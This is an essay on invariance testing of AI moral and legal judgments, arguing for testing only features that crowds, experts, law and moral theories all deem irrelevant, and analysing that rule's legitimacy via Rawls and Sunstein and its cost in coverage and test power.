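# Testing AI judgments only on features that every source calls irrelevant

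## What an invariance test assumes, and what the agreement rule changes

An invariance test checks whether an AI system's judgment stays the same when a tester changes a supposedly irrelevant detail of the input. Testers call this change a perturbation. The property it alters is a feature of the case, such as the wording of a document or the age of a person in it.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran many such tests on Chinese criminal law in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 real court documents, found the sentence in each that states a given fact, such as the defendant's sex, and swapped that fact for an alternative while changing as little else as possible. They gave each version to a language model as a separate query. If the model proposes ten months in prison for a man and eight for a woman who committed exactly the same theft, it fails the test, and we can tell this without knowing the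 correct prison term.

### Judging without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) supplied the premise that a model has made a mistake if two of its answers cannot both be correct, even when nobody can tell whether either one is correct. Fluri and colleagues first tested chess, where the best engines play far better than humans and no human can grade a single evaluation. A beginner can still see that a position and its mirror image, with the colours exchanged, offer the same chances. When they rotated or mirrored positions for the engine Leela Chess Zero, its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69%. They also applied the method to forecasts, which nobody can grade until the event, and to legal judgments, including bail decisions, where people dispute the correct answer.

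The general form is short. Let P be a relation between inputs that a human can verify, and let Q be a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds between the inputs. A model f is consistent if

P(x, x′) implies Q(f(x), f(x′)).

In an invariance test, P means "these two inputs are equivalent for the purpose at hand" and Q means "the two answers are equal, or close". A single violation shows that the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but not which one. Software engineers had long used the same method, called metamorphic testing, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. They applied it to cases where humans can't know the correct answer, rather than cases where finding it just takes a lot of work.

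There are further reasons to use this kind of test for moral judgment. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that panels of paid online respondents, the usual substitute for an answer key, increasingly submit answers written by AI. A second language model is no better as a grader, because we would first have to know that it has the moral competence being tested. Comparing a model's answer with its own answer to an altered version of the case avoids both problems.

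Passing an invariance test means little. A judge who gave every thief twelve months would pass any such test on theft cases, and Kilov and colleagues concede that a model that returned the same bland list of considerations for every dilemma would score as perfectly stable on their own benchmark. The useful information comes from failures, so it is important to know whether an apparent failure is real.

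### The relevance judgment inside the test

In chess, the tester can look up in the rules whether a change to the board affects the game. Rotating the board changes nothing if there are no pawns on it and neither player can castle. If there is even one pawn, the same rotation produces a different game, because pawns move in only one direction.

Law and ethics have no comparable book that lists which features are irrelevant, so someone had to decide that a defendant's sex should not affect the sentence for theft before the difference between ten months and eight could count as a failure. That decision is a relevance judgment, a verdict that a feature should or should not affect the outcome, and every invariance test contains one.

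Aristotle's principle of justice, that like cases should be treated alike, raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls the principle empty until one knows which features make two cases equal. The legal scholar Westen went further, arguing that likeness depends on outside values and that, once those values are known, the principle adds nothing and lawyers should stop invoking it. One need not fully agree with him, because a test that adds nothing to a set of values can still show whether a system acts on them, though it cannot supply the values.

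In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) require a system's verdicts to hold steady while the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and to respond when those features change. They claim that behaviour alone can show this, without any moral standard or expert baseline. This is close to true for their own stability test, which rewords a scenario while keeping its facts and figures, since hardly anyone thinks punctuation should decide whether an agent shuts down a leaking chemical plant. But the test still relies on a judgment about what is relevant, even if that judgment has very wide support. The claim is much harder to sustain when a test changes a person in the scenario rather than the punctuation.

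Wrongly judging a feature irrelevant reverses the scoring rather than just adding noise. Suppose the feature does matter, so that the two versions of a case have different correct answers. A system that gets both right fails the test because its verdict changed. A system that ignores the feature passes, although at least one of its answers is wrong.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from American employment law. A clothing shop forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. It may refuse to allow an applicant's baseball cap, but the law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the shop may not treat a hijab the same way. A test that swapped the cap for a hijab and required the same answer would penalise models that know the law. The paper reviews 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, all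 from before August 2024, and finds that 32 assumed that groups should be treated identically. In many of those settings, such as lending, that may well be the right standard. But a benchmark about who should get a loan or a job has a value built into it, and its designers seldom state which.

Careful designers make exceptions. Hu and colleagues vary the defendant's occupation in their court documents but leave out cases of accepting bribes, where the defendant's job may be legally relevant. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who behaved badly. Some of their edits changed the weather or the time of day. Others added a remark that the other party had done this kind of thing before, and they accept that changing the verdict after such an edit may be a reasonable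 response to new evidence.

### Four sources and one rule

In most of this work, the researchers themselves decide which features are relevant, or ask a colleague or two. The agreement rule instead uses the judgments of four sources: crowds, experts, law and moral theory. For crowds, the share of survey respondents who answer that a feature should make no difference must reach a threshold that the tester sets beforehand. For experts, the judgment is a panel's ruling. For law, it depends on whether the statutes and case law of a particular jurisdiction permit, require or forbid a decision-maker to weigh the feature. A moral theory's judgment is implied by its principles. For example, if only effects on welfare count, then any feature that doesn't affect welfare is irrelevant.

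A survey of a crowd has to ask what should count, because how people decide cases is a poor guide to what they consider irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw et al., 2026) cites findings from moral psychology that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can sway people's moral judgments. Few of those people would defend the smell as a reason for their judgment.

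Let F be all the features that a tester could change in a given kind of decision, and let S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ be the subsets of F that crowds, experts, law and moral theories call irrelevant. The core set, the features that the rule allows into the test, is the intersection:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ S₄.

One dissenting source is enough to keep a feature out of the core set. Membership depends on the decision as well as the feature, so "occupation, in theft" and "occupation, in bribery" are separate entries, and the core set may include the first but not the second. S₄ is itself an intersection because it covers several major moral theories, all of which have to agree. Adding another theory or a fifth source can shrink the core set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

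The agreement rule is modeled on what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same principles from different moral or religious doctrines. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applied this idea to choosing principles for AI. The rule also has a precedent in test design. Fluri and colleagues mostly used constraints that hold without exception, because they preferred soundness, where every violation is a real bug, to completeness, where the test catches every bug. The agreement rule also favors soundness, but for moral questions, and it misses more faults as the sources diverge. It cannot provide the certainty possible in chess, though, because all four sources can be wrong about the same thing.

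### Irrelevant, unfair to use, undecided

A source may call a feature relevant, irrelevant, or relevant but unfair to use. An irrelevant feature has no bearing on the question, while one that is relevant but unfair to use carries information that a decision-maker should still set aside. For example, if loan applicants from one district default more often than others, the district helps predict repayment, but many people would still object to a lender refusing someone because of it.

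Whether the district is judged irrelevant or unfair, the lender should ignore it, but a changed answer means something different in each case. A system that responds to an irrelevant feature has responded to something of no substance, whereas one that responds to an unfair feature may have picked up a real pattern. Whether that was a fault depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up for fairness, and the sources disagree on questions of that sort. The agreement rule therefore counts only plain verdicts of irrelevance. This rule is hard to apply to law, because a statute against discrimination can forbid the use of a trait without any finding on whether the trait predicts anything. A workable convention is to read a ban as a verdict of irrelevance unless other parts of the law treat the trait as informative for the same decision.

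Under the agreement rule, a source's silence about a feature has to keep that feature out of the test. The alternative is to treat silence as consent, so that a feature counts as irrelevant until some source calls it relevant. This resembles the presumption of equality in political philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as giving everyone an equal share unless whoever wants a difference can justify it with reasons that all could accept. But that presumption leaves room for rebuttal, while an automated test logs a failure without giving anyone a chance to argue that the changed detail mattered in that particular case.

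The agreement rule is less restrictive than it sounds, because a source can imply that a feature is irrelevant without mentioning it. For example, a criminal code that lists the only factors a judge may weigh excludes typefaces without naming them, as does any theory that counts only effects on people. A source is truly silent on a feature when a survey didn't cover it, a panel split evenly on it, or a jurisdiction has neither a closed list of factors nor a ruling on it. The feature is then undecided. A feature is contested if at least one source calls it irrelevant and at least one calls it relevant. A new survey may settle an undecided feature, but a contested one stays excluded until somebody changes their mind.

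### What the tests measure

The basic result of an invariance test is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the system's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, and found flip rates of 7.5% for trivial edits and 24.3% for retelling the same conflict from a different point of view.

Neither number means much alone, because language models can give different answers to identical text. The noise floor is the rate at which the verdict changes when the tester runs the same input again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it between 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 8.3%, and conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond chance. That comparison slightly favors the models, because the floor counts a case as unstable if any of three runs disagrees, while the flip rate compares one run on the edited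 text with the model's usual verdict. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs will show some disagreement in about 14% of three-run sets. A floor measured the same way as the flip rate would be lower, so the trivial edits may have had some effect beyond chance.

Other teams handle chance differently. Libert and colleagues run each version of a scenario 100 times and subtract the variance that sampling alone would produce, which is p(1 − p)/n for a verdict that occurs at rate p in n runs. At a rate of one half, the standard deviation is five percentage points. Fluri and colleagues asked a model the same forecasting questions four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the serious inconsistencies that rewording had exposed.

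Three more terms describe the test set and not the model:

- Coverage is the share of features that truly should not matter which the test set includes. If T is the set of those features, the coverage of the core set is |C ∩ T| / |T|. Nobody has a complete list of T, so any figure for coverage rests on an assumption about it.
- Test power is the probability that the test set detects a fault the system really has. It can differ sharply from coverage. A set that includes nine of ten irrelevant features has no power against a system whose only fault concerns the tenth, however many cases the tester runs.
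- A false alarm is a recorded failure where the changed feature was in fact relevant, so that the changed verdict was justified. The hijab and the baseball cap would produce one.

The agreement rule aims to reduce false alarms, and it pays in coverage and power.

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses all four sources together, but the parts exist separately. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowds, though these were verdicts on everyday situations such as helping a friend, not on which details of a case should count. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check whether the details they had added to moral dilemmas were irrelevant, and stopped after 30 dilemmas because the two agreed almost completely. Hu and colleagues come closest, using two of the four sources. Legal experts chose their features, and they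 based exclusions on Chinese law. Moral theory is the source least used as a filter, and Libert and colleagues count independence from it as an advantage of their method. The agreement rule combines these pieces, so for now the evidence on how it would perform has to come from tests built for other purposes.

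## Why agreement might make a test legitimate

A developer whose system fails a moral test can object that the test enforces somebody else's morality. The agreement rule is meant to prevent that objection. It is modeled on an idea from political philosophy, where people raise the same objection to laws.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, started from what he called the fact of pluralism. Free people go on holding opposed religious and philosophical views, and only an oppressive state could keep a whole society loyal to one of them. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, this disagreement comes from the normal working of human reason in fairly good conditions, although critics have disputed this at length. On his view, a democracy therefore cannot base its institutions on Catholicism or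 utilitarianism without imposing that doctrine on people who have decent grounds for rejecting it.

Rawls's alternative was a limited set of principles for a society's main institutions, which people could accept on the basis of quite different doctrines. He gave the example of three people. The first is a religious believer whose faith teaches toleration. The second is a liberal who follows Kant or Mill and derives the basic liberties from an ideal of autonomy or individuality. The third has no system and thinks that political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people reach from different premises. The core set follows the same model, since it is the overlap of four lists.

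In an overlapping consensus, people agree on something moral, for moral reasons, and would stand by it even if their own side came to dominate. Rawls used this last condition to distinguish a consensus from a truce, or modus vivendi, which each side keeps only while it suits them, as two states might keep a treaty. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had only a truce where they tolerated each other, because both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and neither could win. Rawls also thought that a truce could grow into a consensus over generations, as people came to value the arrangement and adjusted their doctrines to fit it.

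The definition in *Political Liberalism*, quoted in *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011), covers only reasonable doctrines that last and attract a sizable following. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) called citizens reasonable when they see one another as free and equal, offer fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms even when this goes against their own interests, as long as others do too. His criterion of reciprocity requires people who propose terms to think that others could reasonably accept them as equals, without pressure or manipulation. For example, Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy, could understand Calvin's reasons for wanting him dead but had no reason to accept them.

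A reasonable doctrine need not be liberal. In a 1998 letter, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), Rawls held that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, could support a constitutional democracy. He excluded people who would use the state to enforce their whole creed. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) added that calling such enforcement unreasonable does not mean calling the creed false.

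### From legitimate laws to legitimate tests

The argument for tests applies the same reasoning to a much smaller object.

1. The people who will live with an AI system's decisions hold different moral views, and argument will not bring them all to one.
2. When a regulator blocks a system because it failed a test, or an appeal court throws out a decision for the same reason, someone is exercising power over someone else. By the criterion of reciprocity, the losing side should get reasons that it could accept.
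3. Anyone can check that the verdict changed by running the system again, so the relevance judgment is the main place where values come in.
4. If the feature belongs to the core set, ordinary opinion, expert judgment, the law and the major moral theories all support that judgment.
5. The losing side therefore cannot dismiss the result as the product of a rival morality, because the morality it would appeal to gives the same answer.

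The losing side can still dispute the facts by arguing that the perturbation also changed something else, or that the difference lies within the noise floor. It can also admit the failure but deny that it matters much. Four sources may agree that the color of a defendant's car should not affect the sentence without agreeing that a flip rate of 2% justifies taking a product off the market. Rawls argued that in politics, too, an agreement on justice is worthless unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence. A regulator would have to announce the method of measurement and the highest acceptable flip rate before running the test, and defend both in public.

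How much legitimacy a test needs depends on who uses it. Rawls applied his standard to judges, officials and candidates for office, and most strictly to judges. He exempted what he called the "background culture" of churches, universities and other associations. A research team that publishes a benchmark has no power to punish anyone, and may test whatever it likes if it is open about its values. Judges do have that power, but they can hardly object to a test of a feature that they must ignore under their own statutes. For them, the test's legitimacy comes mostly from the law, and the other three sources mainly keep bad law out of the test.

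### Agreement as a target for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought the idea into AI research in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, and that building it into powerful systems anyway would be a form of domination. He therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles and considered three candidates: overlapping consensus, adding up people's views fairly, and asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

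Gabriel thought human rights came closest to a worldwide overlapping consensus, since people support them on grounds as different as the sanctity of life and the promotion of welfare. But he also noticed that rights not to be harmed have wider support than rights to goods such as health care, but give less guidance. A list of irrelevant features is like the first kind of right, because it specifies what a sentencing system should ignore but not how long a sentence should be.

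Gabriel was more doubtful about the many codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them had found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. But people who endorse "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only procedures or also who gains and who loses, Gabriel pointed out. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. Agreement on which features are irrelevant is less vulnerable to vague wording, because "the color of the defendant's car" leaves little to interpret, but it is just as vulnerable to the tester asking too narrow a range of people.

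Later proposals deal more directly with cases where agreement fails. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have negotiated, and they expect these standards to differ between systems. They would not always let the majority decide when people disagree. For example, copyright holders could veto a model that can write copyrighted stories, even though most users might enjoy it. For judgments about harm, a developer could recruit the people most exposed to it, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

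Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give a veto to someone who has something to lose from what the system does. The agreement rule instead lets any source veto a test, which protects the developer. The person with something to lose may be a defendant who wants the feature tested.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat agreement as an ideal that is usually too expensive to reach. In one version of the ideal, the best arrangement x is the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

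∏ Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what person i gains compared with having no agreement. If anyone gains nothing, the whole product is zero, however much the others gain. Since a system can rarely work this out, it picks a method m that leads to some arrangement xₘ, and chooses the method that maximizes

E[∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

the expected mutual benefit minus the cost of using the method. The cheapest method is to apply a stored rule from an earlier agreement. A system can also simulate the bargaining, at more expense. For new situations that involve many parties and need a definite settlement, Levine and colleagues recommend real negotiation among real people, as in a citizens' assembly.

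In these terms, the core set is a collection of settled rules, and a contested feature is a reason to negotiate. The four sources could not negotiate themselves, though, because a statute and a survey cannot trade concessions the way people can until everyone gains something.

### Agreeing on a feature without agreeing on a principle

A model from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein may suit the rule better. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein recalled the blindfolded figure of Justice and said of real judges that "what they should be blind to is perhaps the key question for law". He doubted that people who disagree deeply would settle such questions by finding a shared principle. Judges have many cases, little time and no common theory, but they still manage to agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for it. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement.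 Outside the courts, people can likewise support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some want ecological stability, some hope for new medicines, and others believe we have duties to nature.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, wrote that when such people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In the lectures, Sunstein contrasted this with the overlapping consensus, which mainly concerns people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argued that agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" makes it possible to write a constitution, and agreement on particular practices makes it possible to live under one. A test of car color is plainly closer to agreement on particulars.

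The lectures open with Justice Stephen Breyer's explanation of why the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. He said there were good arguments in every direction, and that if you ask your friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, their lists won't match. But the same friends would presumably all agree that the color of a burglar's car shouldn't affect how much punishment he deserves.

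This requires even less agreement than Sunstein described, because his judges have to agree on the result. If one person would give a burglar six months and another would give him three years, they can still agree that the color of his car should make no difference, and an invariance test requires no further agreement. A regulator can also report that car color changed a sentence without disputing anyone's deeper beliefs, such as a developer's Kantianism.

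Agreement without a shared reason doesn't extend to new cases as a principle does. If the sources agree that a car's color is irrelevant but share no reason for thinking so, we cannot infer that they agree about its make, which may hint at the owner's wealth. The tester therefore has to ask about each feature separately. It would also help to record a modest reason for each verdict, such as "it has nothing to do with the offense", since otherwise nobody can tell whether a particular perturbation changed the thing the sources had in mind.

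### Can a statute, a survey and a theory agree?

Rawls's consensus is between citizens and the doctrines they hold. The sources here are a survey, a panel, a statute and a moral theory, which are much less alike. Only people can endorse anything, so "agreement" here means that four quite different procedures produced the same result.

This doesn't defeat the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, social contract theorists gave up on actual consent because they wanted to justify uses of power that went against some people's will. The case for the test doesn't depend on actual consent either, so it doesn't matter that a statute can't give it. Each source stands in for people who would object on one kind of ground: the law, common opinion, professional knowledge or moral principle. If none of these supports the claim that the feature matters,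 an objector has few arguments left. But agreement among all four sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't fully independent. Legislators listen to voters, and legal experts learn from the law what counts as relevant.

A more serious difference is that the agreement rule collects existing verdicts and keeps the overlap, which is roughly what Rawls warned against. He called a conception of justice "political in the wrong way" if it was designed to win over the doctrines that people happen to hold now. He built his own from the idea of society as fair cooperation, and only afterwards asked whether people of different beliefs could accept it. A tester could get closer to his method by starting from the purpose of the decision, listing the features that shouldn't matter with a reason for each, and then using the four sources only to remove features from the list. The core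 set would be no larger, but each feature in it would be supported by a reason as well as by the sources' agreement.

The core set may also contain features that rest on a truce rather than shared conviction, like the one under which Catholics and Protestants once tolerated each other. By the convention for reading the law, a ban on using a trait normally counts as a verdict that the trait is irrelevant. But a legislature may have passed the ban by two votes in exchange for something else, and the next legislature may repeal it. This doesn't invalidate today's test, but the tester should date the core set and revise it when the law changes.

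The most awkward difference is that the agreement rule, as it stands, lets any source block any feature, whereas Rawls gave no veto to unreasonable doctrines, such as those that deny people's equal standing. Some legal codes give a woman's testimony half the weight of a man's in certain cases. If the sources include such a code, a witness's sex counts as relevant, and the rule would drop it from the test. To avoid this, the tester has to disqualify that part of the law for denying women equal standing. That adds a moral commitment to a rule that was attractive because it seemed to need none. It seems better to adopt the commitment openly than to let the worst law in the set limit what gets tested.

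### What each moral theory can call irrelevant

Any one major moral theory is enough to exclude a feature from the core set, and act utilitarians would have to exclude every feature. They hold that the right act in case x is the available act a with the largest V(a, x), the total welfare that results if the decision-maker does a in x. On this view, a feature matters whenever changing it changes which act is right.

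For any feature, we can describe a case where this happens. Suppose a gang has sworn to burn down a street if the court jails a man in red shoes. The color of his shoes then affects how many people get hurt. An act utilitarian therefore cannot name any feature that never matters in sentencing, so the core set would be empty.

The rule must also require each source to judge whether the feature matters *with consequences held fixed*. If a perturbation turns x into x′ without changing the value of any available act, so that V(a, x′) = V(a, x) for every a, the best act stays the same and the act utilitarian has to call the change irrelevant. Real decision-makers don't know the consequences, so the condition has to cover evidence about them too. A defendant's postcode may have no causal effect but still help predict reoffending, and a utilitarian who judges acts by expected welfare would use it.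 The case has to be written to prevent that inference, for example by giving the same assessed risk of reoffending in both versions.

Under this condition, the act utilitarian's answer reverses, because intentions, promises and remorse are irrelevant once their effects are equal. Act utilitarianism therefore no longer keeps anything out of the core set, and any exclusions come from the other theories.

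| Theory | What makes an act right | What can matter even when consequences are equal | What the tester has to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | It produces the most welfare | Nothing | The expected consequences of every available act |
| Kantian ethics | It follows a principle that everyone could act on, and respects persons | Intention, consent, promises | What the agent is trying to do |
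| Contractualism | It follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject | Anything that gives an affected person a fair complaint | Who is affected, and how |
| Virtue ethics | A person of good character would do it | Motive, loyalty, remorse | The role of the person deciding |

Rawls had a similar difficulty with utilitarianism. He doubted that it could join his consensus, because suppressing some people's liberties might sometimes raise total welfare, and he hoped for an indirect version that would support the liberties as a means to welfare. An indirect utilitarian could likewise favor a public rule that judges must ignore postcodes, believing that errors and abuse would do more harm than losing the information. But that reason makes the postcode unfair to use, not irrelevant, so the postcode would stay out of the core set, and holding consequences fixed is the cleaner solution.

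Kantians judge the principle on which a person acts, and how to describe that principle is an old problem. Anyone can write a detail into a principle, as in "I will steal from people who wear red shoes". To call shoe color irrelevant, a Kantian has to allow only details that play some part in what the person is trying to achieve. The color of the victim's shoes plays no part in a thief's aim of getting money.

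For contractualists who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a feature is irrelevant if nobody affected could reasonably object to a principle that ignores it. The objection must be one that anyone in the same position could make. A defendant's name is therefore irrelevant, and so is the fact that he is the judge's cousin.

Virtue ethicists are harder to satisfy, because many of them deny that anyone can list the relevant features in advance. They think a wise person sees what matters in the particular case. Specifying the role of the person judging helps here, though holding consequences fixed does not. A friend may rightly care that the burglar is an old schoolmate, but a just judge should ignore it when passing sentence. Virtue ethicists can therefore say what is irrelevant for someone in the judge's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue differently but reach a similar position, tying an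 AI system's standards to its social role.

Remorse is an example of a feature that the test would exclude because the sources disagree about it. Suppose a burglar apologizes and, according to the case file, the apology changes neither his risk of reoffending nor how the victim feels. An act utilitarian must then call the apology irrelevant, but a virtue ethicist may answer that it reveals his character and that a merciful judge would weigh it.

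All four theories call the color of his car irrelevant and, more importantly, his sex. But a utilitarian will agree about sex only if the file gives the man and the woman the same risk of reoffending and the same number of children at home. If a test changes only the word "male" to "female", the reader may guess that the woman has children to look after. A fairer test may therefore need extra sentences in both versions to keep the consequences the same.

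### Objections to agreement as a ground of legitimacy

All four sources could share a prejudice. In 1995 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a similar objection to Rawls's overlapping consensus. He argued that people's acceptance of a principle may show that their society will be stable, but doesn't show that the principle deserves acceptance. Rawls had already declined to treat agreement as proof of truth, and left individual citizens to judge whether a principle is true. The agreement rule can likewise show that a developer has no obvious ground for complaint, but not that the relevance judgment is correct.

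If a shared prejudice leads everyone to think that an irrelevant feature matters, as English judges once thought a witness's religion did, the test omits that feature and covers less. The opposite mistake produces false alarms, because the test then includes a feature that does matter. In eighteenth-century England, the law and most people gave little or no weight to an animal's pain, so a test built on their views would have penalized a system for taking a horse's suffering into account.

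In 1789, however, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued that what counts is whether a being can suffer, and his dissent would have kept that feature off the list of features every source calls irrelevant. This is probably the best reason to include moral theories among the sources, since a theory can have implications that hardly anyone at the time has noticed, but somebody still has to notice them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators miss certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, systems trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. A tester who relies on people like these annotators to apply the theories runs the same risk.

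A different objection is that choosing the sources is a contested moral choice. Religion is the obvious omission. Rawls's own example starts with a religious believer, but the four sources include believers only as survey respondents, experts or voters. An observant Jew may hold that it matters whether someone did something on the Sabbath. The tester can answer by adding religious teaching as a fifth source. But adding enough sources would leave no features in the core set, so the tester has to stop somewhere, and agreement alone cannot justify the stopping point.

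Because any single source can veto a feature, a developer who chose the expert panel could also look for experts willing to call its product's weak spot relevant. Someone other than the developer should pick the sources before anyone has seen the results, and publish every source's verdict on every feature. Critics could then work out the core set for their own preferred list of sources. The choice of sources would still not be neutral, but people could see how much it changed the core set.

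The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, a critic of both Rawls and Habermas, holds that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects the balance of power at the time. Suppose lenders profit from using applicants' postcodes, and pay for research by experts who call postcodes relevant. As long as they keep the dispute going, the test will not include postcodes. Applicants who lose loans have no comparable power, because no number of complaints can add postcodes to the test.

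Defenders of the rule can answer that leaving a feature untested does not mean approving of it, and that contested questions belong to ordinary politics. Rawls similarly held that a majority could not vote for slavery, but he left questions such as the details of fair distribution open to debate. The defenders' answer works only if some legislature takes up the open questions. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* argues that even in Rawls's own theory, the agreed part is so narrow and abstract that citizens still end up justifying coercion by their private doctrines. In AI, when no law covers a contested feature, whoever trains the model decides how to treat it, perhaps without realizing it. Mouffe is therefore right to worry that leaving the feature untested favors current practice.

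One response is to adopt a looser rule than unanimity, but a more modest one is to measure contested features without grading them. The tester changes the postcode and publishes the flip rate, listing which sources call postcodes relevant and which don't, but records neither a pass nor a failure. This goes beyond the agreement rule, but it needs no consensus because the tester isn't claiming that anyone made a mistake. The lenders could still prevent a recorded failure, but their applicants would know how often changing the postcode changes the answer.

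## How much coverage and power full agreement costs

Whenever one source wrongly marks an irrelevant feature as relevant, the tester can no longer use that feature to look for faults. How many features are lost this way depends on how well each source tells irrelevant features from relevant ones, and on whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

### Multiplying the sources

A source clears a feature when it judges the feature irrelevant. Let aᵢ be the probability that source i clears a feature that truly is irrelevant, and bᵢ the probability that it wrongly clears a relevant one. Because silence keeps a feature out, aᵢ falls short of 1 both when a source is mistaken and when it has never considered the question. If the sources reach their verdicts independently, the core set keeps an irrelevant feature with probability

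A = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄

and admits a relevant one with probability

B = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄.

A is the expected coverage of the core set. B is the rate at which features that can cause false alarms get in.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors diagnose a disease only if several tests all come back positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this the AND rule for two tests and the unanimity rule for more in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. It is also called "believe the negative", because a single negative result rules out the diagnosis. Doctors who follow this rule give fewer healthy people a false diagnosis, but they miss more people who are sick.

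Suppose that 40 features should not matter in some decision, that the system is wrongly sensitive to each with probability 5%, and that each source has a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. These values are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A tester who knew all 40 features would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of testing at least one to which the system is wrongly sensitive. Under the agreement rule, only a fraction A = 0.8⁴ = 0.41 of the features survive, which is about 16, and the chance falls to 56%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.05A)⁴⁰, because a feature can reveal a fault only if the system is wrongly sensitive to it and every source has cleared it.

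| Sources that must all agree | Irrelevant features kept, out of 40 | Chance of testing a faulty feature | Chance of admitting a given relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true list) | 40 | 87% | 0 |
| One | 32 | 80% | 10% |
| Two | 26 | 73% | 1% |
| Three | 20 | 65% | 0.1% |
| Four | 16 | 56% | 0.01% |

The first few sources prevent most of the errors. Suppose the tester is also considering 40 features that are relevant, but doesn't know they are. One source alone would wrongly call four of them irrelevant on average, so about one feature in nine on its list would produce false alarms. Requiring a second source to agree cuts the four to 0.4, and a third cuts it to 0.04. Adding a fourth removes only another 0.036 of a relevant feature on average, and it also removes four features that really are irrelevant. That is worthwhile only if including one relevant feature does more harm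 than losing over 100 irrelevant ones. It might, for a court that would throw out the whole test after one unjustified failure, but that's hard to believe for a developer who is just looking for bugs.

Requiring unanimity does save work. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that clinics testing for HIV commonly give the second, more expensive test only to people who were positive on the first. A tester can likewise start with the cheapest source and show each later source only the features that all earlier sources called irrelevant. With 40 irrelevant and 40 relevant candidates, the four sources would then give about 160 verdicts in total instead of 320, and the core set would be the same.

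### When the sources share their mistakes

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* acknowledges that researchers commonly assume medical tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics. Manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's. Independence is even less safe to assume among voters, legislators and legal experts, because they learn so much from one another.

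Fanshawe and colleagues report on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If those errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Both tests were positive for 8 of the 10 patients with cancer, compared with about 7 expected if the results had been independent. Ten cancers are too few to be strong evidence, but the difference is in the direction theory predicts. When tests tend to agree, requiring all of them to be positive misses fewer real cases but lets through more false positives than it would if the tests were independent.

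To see what this does to the core set, suppose that for a share r of features all four sources simply repeat one common opinion, and that they judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two sources is then r, and the formulas become

A = r·a + (1 − r)·a⁴

B = r·b + (1 − r)·b⁴.

With r = 0.25, coverage rises from 41% to 51%, or about 20 features, and the chance of testing a faulty one rises from 56% to 64%. But B becomes 250 times as high, rising from 0.01% to 2.5%, and on average one of the 40 relevant features now gets into the test. Even r = 0.01 makes B 11 times as high. The 0.01% figure therefore depends almost entirely on independence, so a tester should not quote it to defend a real core set.

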